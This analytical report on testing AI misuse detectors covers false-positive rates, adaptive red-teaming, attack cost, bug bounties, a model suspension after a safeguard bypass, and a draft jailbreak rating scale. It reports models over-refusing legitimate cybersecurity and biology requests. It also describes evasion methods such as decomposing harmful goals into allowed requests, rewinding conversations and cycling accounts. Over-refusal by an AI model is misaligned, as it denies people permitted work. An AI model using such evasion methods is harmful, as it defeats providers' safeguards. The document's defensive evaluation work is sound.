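One remedy is to pair each attack with an innocent case that resembles it. *Evaluating Deception* recommends giving the innocent cases the same surface features, such as urgency or appeals to authority. On Mishra and colleagues' matched synthetic sessions, the fixed-weight score flagged two-thirds of the innocent sessions when its threshold was meant to catch 90% of attacks.

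The choice of innocent cases can change which detector looks better. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) scores each guard by subtracting the percentage of innocent prompts it blocks from the percentage of harmful prompts it blocks. With ordinary innocent prompts, two text guards scored 87 and 80 points. With innocent prompts chosen to be difficult, the first guard's score fell to 22 and the second's only to 71. A provider that tested only ordinary prompts would probably have chosen the worse guard.

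Matched cases can't show how often a detector would raise false alarms in live use, because most real users send nothing that resembles an attack. Abbasi and colleagues measured how a detector's precision changes with the mix of innocent sessions. At a 2% attack rate, one detector's precision was 11.7% if all the innocent sessions were plain, 7.6% if about a quarter were difficult, and 3.9% if all were difficult. A test report should give the false-positive rate for each kind of innocent session, so that a provider can weight the rates by its own traffic.

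Outside researchers have little real traffic to test on. Mishra and colleagues used public chats in place of customers' logs, but people who publish their chats may not be typical users. Agent sessions are even scarcer, and Abbasi and colleagues had only 392 benign runs from AgentDojo.

When attacks are rare, a detector needs a very low false-positive rate, which a small sample cannot establish. The word-based classifier flagged none of the 825 innocent sessions in the AgentDrift test, but its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, and with one attack per 1,000 sessions, its precision could be as low as 16%. To be reasonably confident that a false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 innocent sessions with no false alarms.

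An agent's tools also change after the test. Abbasi and colleagues replaced every tool name in their test sessions with one the detectors had never seen. One detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the second detector's rate between 5% and 7%. A provider that connects its agent to new tools should therefore measure the false-positive rate again, even if its users' behaviour hasn't changed.

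### Who receives the false alarms

An overall false-positive rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed across users. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of a security engineer's sessions and 0.1% of everyone else's. After 20 sessions, the engineer has an 88% chance of at least one flag, while another user has a 2% chance. A rule that closes accounts after repeated flags would affect almost only people like the engineer.

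*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Language models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security terms. They refused most often when students asked for help hardening systems, analysing malware or assessing vulnerabilities, which are among a defender's most urgent tasks. The study measured the models' own refusals, but a session detector that responds to the same vocabulary would probably wrongly flag the same people.

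Biologists face a similar problem, and its size varies greatly between models. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often each of three Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

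Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences, so much of the burden that Sonnet 5 placed on biologists was avoidable. Haiku 4.5 rejected only one sequence, a harmless one, on the grounds of bad formatting. It let every toxin through, so its near-perfect record on harmless sequences is worthless. These figures also cover refusals by models, not alarms from session detectors.

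People who write in less common languages could also be wrongly flagged more often if a detector's training data contained few innocent conversations in their language. Suppose 2% of a service's users write in such a language, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of their sessions and 1% of everyone else's. These users would receive 29% of the false alarms, even though the overall false-positive rate of 1.4% looks acceptable. Finding such a gap requires measuring the rate separately for each language, with far more data than most tests contain. In a test with 8,000 innocent conversations, 160 would be in this language, enough to reveal a rate of 20% but too few to reliably distinguish 1% from 3%.

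## Measuring resistance to evasion

A real attacker can notice a refusal and change the next attempt. *Adaptive testing* measures how well a detector performs against such an attacker, unlike a fixed test set, whose attacks stay the same however the detector responds.

A classifier can score perfectly on a fixed set of examples and still fail an adaptive test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's classifiers got the highest possible score on a fixed set of harmful cybersecurity examples, but the company does not expect them to be perfectly robust. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, an attacker that learned from each refusal succeeded about twice as often as one that did not adapt.

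Results on a fixed set can also improve because a provider has blocked the particular techniques in it. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks, counted how many worked on each of three Claude models. The number fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though testing on Fable 5 ended early and 0DIN expected that count to rise. The fall is real progress against known techniques, but it is weak evidence of resistance to new ones, and an attacker needs only one technique that works.

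### Conditions to fix before the test

Before an adaptive test, the tester has to decide what the attacker knows, how many attempts and accounts they get, what feedback they see, and what counts as success. Changing any of these can reverse the result.

An attacker who can read a detector's scores is harder to stop than one who sees only the model's replies. A provider can find out how much its safeguards depend on secrecy by testing them against the better-informed attacker.

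The number of accounts testers can use matters most for stateful detectors, which gain evidence from each failed attempt. If testers can open a new account after every refusal, the detector never builds up a history. If they use one account that the provider has agreed not to close, they can continue long after an ordinary attacker would have lost access.

Visible blocks help attackers more than silent flags do, as Anthropic found when it tried using Claude's self-assessment to block live. Hiding blocks from the attacker during a test would therefore make a blocking detector look stronger than it is, while revealing silent flags would make a monitoring system look weaker than it is.

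People can agree on what a model wrote and still disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of dangerous behaviours. Unless such definitions are set in advance, a provider can dismiss an awkward result as minor, or a hacker can present a harmless answer as a breach.

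Anthropic's adaptive test, rewind-attacker, fixes most of these conditions. The attacker is a language model without safety training that plays a human tester seeking help with cyberattacks. It can call the protected model up to 400 times, sees when a classifier blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Each task has a goal that a program can check, such as whether files in an isolated test environment have been encrypted. After eight runs per model, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

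That finding applies to a limit of 400 calls, and allowing more attempts can change the result a great deal, as it did for TurnGate.

Rewind-attacker is also a better test of classifiers than of account-level detection. When a real attacker abandons a line of questioning, the refusals stay in the account history. Anthropic's description of the test does not mention account closures or whether any detector keeps a record of rewound attempts. A provider could measure how much the history helps detection by running the same attacker twice, once with that record and once without.

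### What an attack costs

Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If every safeguard fails eventually, measuring the time and effort needed to break one is more informative than reporting only that testers broke it, because that report would be the same for a safeguard that failed in ten minutes and one that lasted months.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured that cost in dollars. It tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded for under $300 each, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The failures put a lower limit on an attacker's costs but do not show that the models were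 unbreakable. All four models now have successors.

Gray Swan, a security company, publishes more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. From its own tests, it estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The tests include single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

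If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average. How much that costs depends on what the provider does about the failures. Suppose the provider detects every failed attempt and closes an account after a set number of them:

| Failed attempts before the account closes | Average number of accounts lost before the first success |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 |
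| 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 23 |
| 1 | 70 |

The same model with the same classifiers is therefore much more expensive to attack on a service that closes accounts quickly. But if a verified account costs $3, as in the earlier example, 23 of them cost only about $70. Closing accounts after three flags would also shut out many security engineers. Closures become a serious expense for attackers only if the provider can link new accounts to old ones or make new accounts harder to get.

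A tester should measure success after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts directly. Calculating it from the success rate for one attempt assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts are not. Some requests may never work however often the attacker repeats them, while others may work every time. Persistence can also weaken a safeguard. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, protections against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

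Each flag increases the attacker's risk, even when none stops the attack, because it gives the provider another reason to investigate. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute got past strong classifiers that judge single exchanges. The attack used accounts exempt from bans, and it raised so many flags that the paper recommends monitoring across interactions as well.

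That recommendation works only if the provider can add up the flags, which is harder when an attacker mixes in harmless requests or uses accounts that the provider cannot link to each other. A useful test report would state how much money and working time the attack took, how many flags it raised, and how many accounts the provider would have closed. Skilled working time may be the largest of these burdens, but attackers need much less of it once someone automates or publishes the technique.

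### Red teams, bounties and outside institutes

A *red team* is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic hired two companies to attack the cybersecurity safeguards, and Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker against them:

| Tester | Effort or test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; 11 possible breaks to review |
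| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | 24 code files with known flaws | Found flaws, which the rules allow, but no working attack program |
| Gray Swan | 100 harmful questions and 100 with both good and bad uses | Useful answers to two questions, neither from the harmful set |

These are strong results for the classifiers, but the samples are small. Gray Swan's attacker failed on all 100 harmful questions, yet its true success rate on similar questions could still be about 3%. Prompt counts are also hard to compare, because people making 6,500 requests on a few difficult tasks involves a different kind of effort from sending 6,500 automated prompts.

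How many of the 11 possible breaks at Trajectory Labs count as successful depends on the definition of success. On review, Anthropic found that one was permitted work, in which the model identified and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, the testers used decomposition, and the policy allowed each separate request. Six of those ten produced no working *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The other four did, but only after a less capable model supplied the steps that turned the material into an attack. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective.

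Trajectory Labs never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. The four sessions that combined it with a weaker model would still count as successes under Brown and colleagues' decomposition benchmark, which scores what the attacker ends up with. How much harm Fable 5.1 added depends on what the weaker model could have done without it. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results unaided. Giving the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable 5.1, but with the same human effort, would test this.

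Those ten sessions are also useful for testing behaviour-based detection, because each request was acceptable on its own but the combination was not. The published results cover what the classifiers blocked, but not whether Anthropic's account-level monitoring would have flagged the testers. Red teams usually need their accounts to stay open during testing, but a provider can run their logs through its monitoring afterwards to find when it would have closed each account.

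A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for weaknesses they report, which brings in more people and more varied ideas than a contract with one company. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers. Davies and colleagues report that participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats over seven days. Four of them got harmful answers to the eight target questions, and one found a fully universal jailbreak. A provider should look at the best attacker as well as the average, because one success was enough to defeat the system even though nearly everyone failed. The cascade that later replaced those classifiers has been through its own paid testing.

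Since July 2026, researchers have been able to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the reporting platform HackerOne. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Reporting remains difficult elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A low number of reported jailbreaks may therefore reflect poor reporting channels as much as strong safeguards.

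Government institutes can test a model before its release and have less commercial interest in the result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Fable 5.2, which was released in November. Tests of the underlying model show its capabilities and behaviour but don't measure how well Fable's safeguards resist evasion.

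Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. In early use, they blocked about 55% fewer requests, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes the new cybersecurity safeguards as similar to those on Opus 5.5. The drop in blocks benefits honest users, but it doesn't show whether robustness changed. Attacks are such a small share of ordinary traffic that the classifiers could start missing all of them without noticeably changing the number of blocks. Only an adaptive test at the new settings can support Anthropic's claim of equal robustness.

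### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after it learned of a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and found that several weaker models, such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic concluded that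 the technique had only got through requests that were probably harmless and that the safeguards blocked as a safety margin.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. It also says CAISI's researchers, who tested the safeguards before and after the change, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

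The 99% is the detection rate for one known technique, measured after Anthropic had trained a classifier to catch it. It shows that the fix worked, but not how well the classifier would detect a different technique, or how long an attacker who could see the blocks would need to alter the known one. To measure those, Anthropic would have had to give the Amazon researchers, or others with similar skills, access to the new version and a fixed number of attempts.

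Even for the known technique, blocking 99% of attempts may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, about 70 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may contain information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If so, repeated attempts would gain little. They would also give a stateful detector dozens of blocked requests to act on.

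The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although the technique it guarded against had, by Anthropic's account, revealed nothing unusual. Anthropic later narrowed what it blocks. Since September, Fable 5.1 has allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some of what the Amazon researchers obtained might no longer count as a bypass.

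### The draft Jailbreak Rating Framework

The government, Amazon and Anthropic had no common scale for rating how serious the reported bypass was. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a draft scale. Kumari notes that it covers only attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, so it does not rate help with biological weapons, for example.

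Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each with a score from 0 to 3:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated types of cyberattack |
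| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other components can move it. The baseline shifts as publicly available tools improve, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. The Forum is accepting comments on the draft until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then.

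The scale would probably have given the Amazon technique a capability gain of 0, since weaker models could produce the same results. A jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful, but ordinary security procedures should deal with it. If everyone had accepted such a scale in June, the case against taking the model away from all its users for 19 days would have been clearer.

None of the four components measures whether the provider would detect the attacker afterwards. Suppose the same technique works on a service that notices the pattern and closes the account within an hour, and on another that keeps no history. The technique could get the same rating on both, although an agent could run a much longer attack on the second.

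Monitoring might indirectly lower the score for ease of discovery. If a provider closes accounts quickly, finding a new technique takes more accounts and more money. But the score no longer reflects that benefit once someone publishes the technique, because anyone can then look it up, however quickly the provider would catch people who use it.

Anthropic's draft scale from July has the same gap. It uses four similar components, and assessors can raise the resulting level at their discretion but never lower it. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among its other layers of protection, so a provider that caught every user of a jailbreak within minutes could not lower the rating for that reason.

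Ignoring later detection makes sense when a single answer does the damage, but less so for agents. The operations Anthropic disrupted in 2026 continued over many sessions, and a provider that stops such an operation on its second day prevents most of what would have followed. The Forum could keep its rating of the technique and add a separate measure of the service, such as how much of an attack a user could complete before the provider stopped it.
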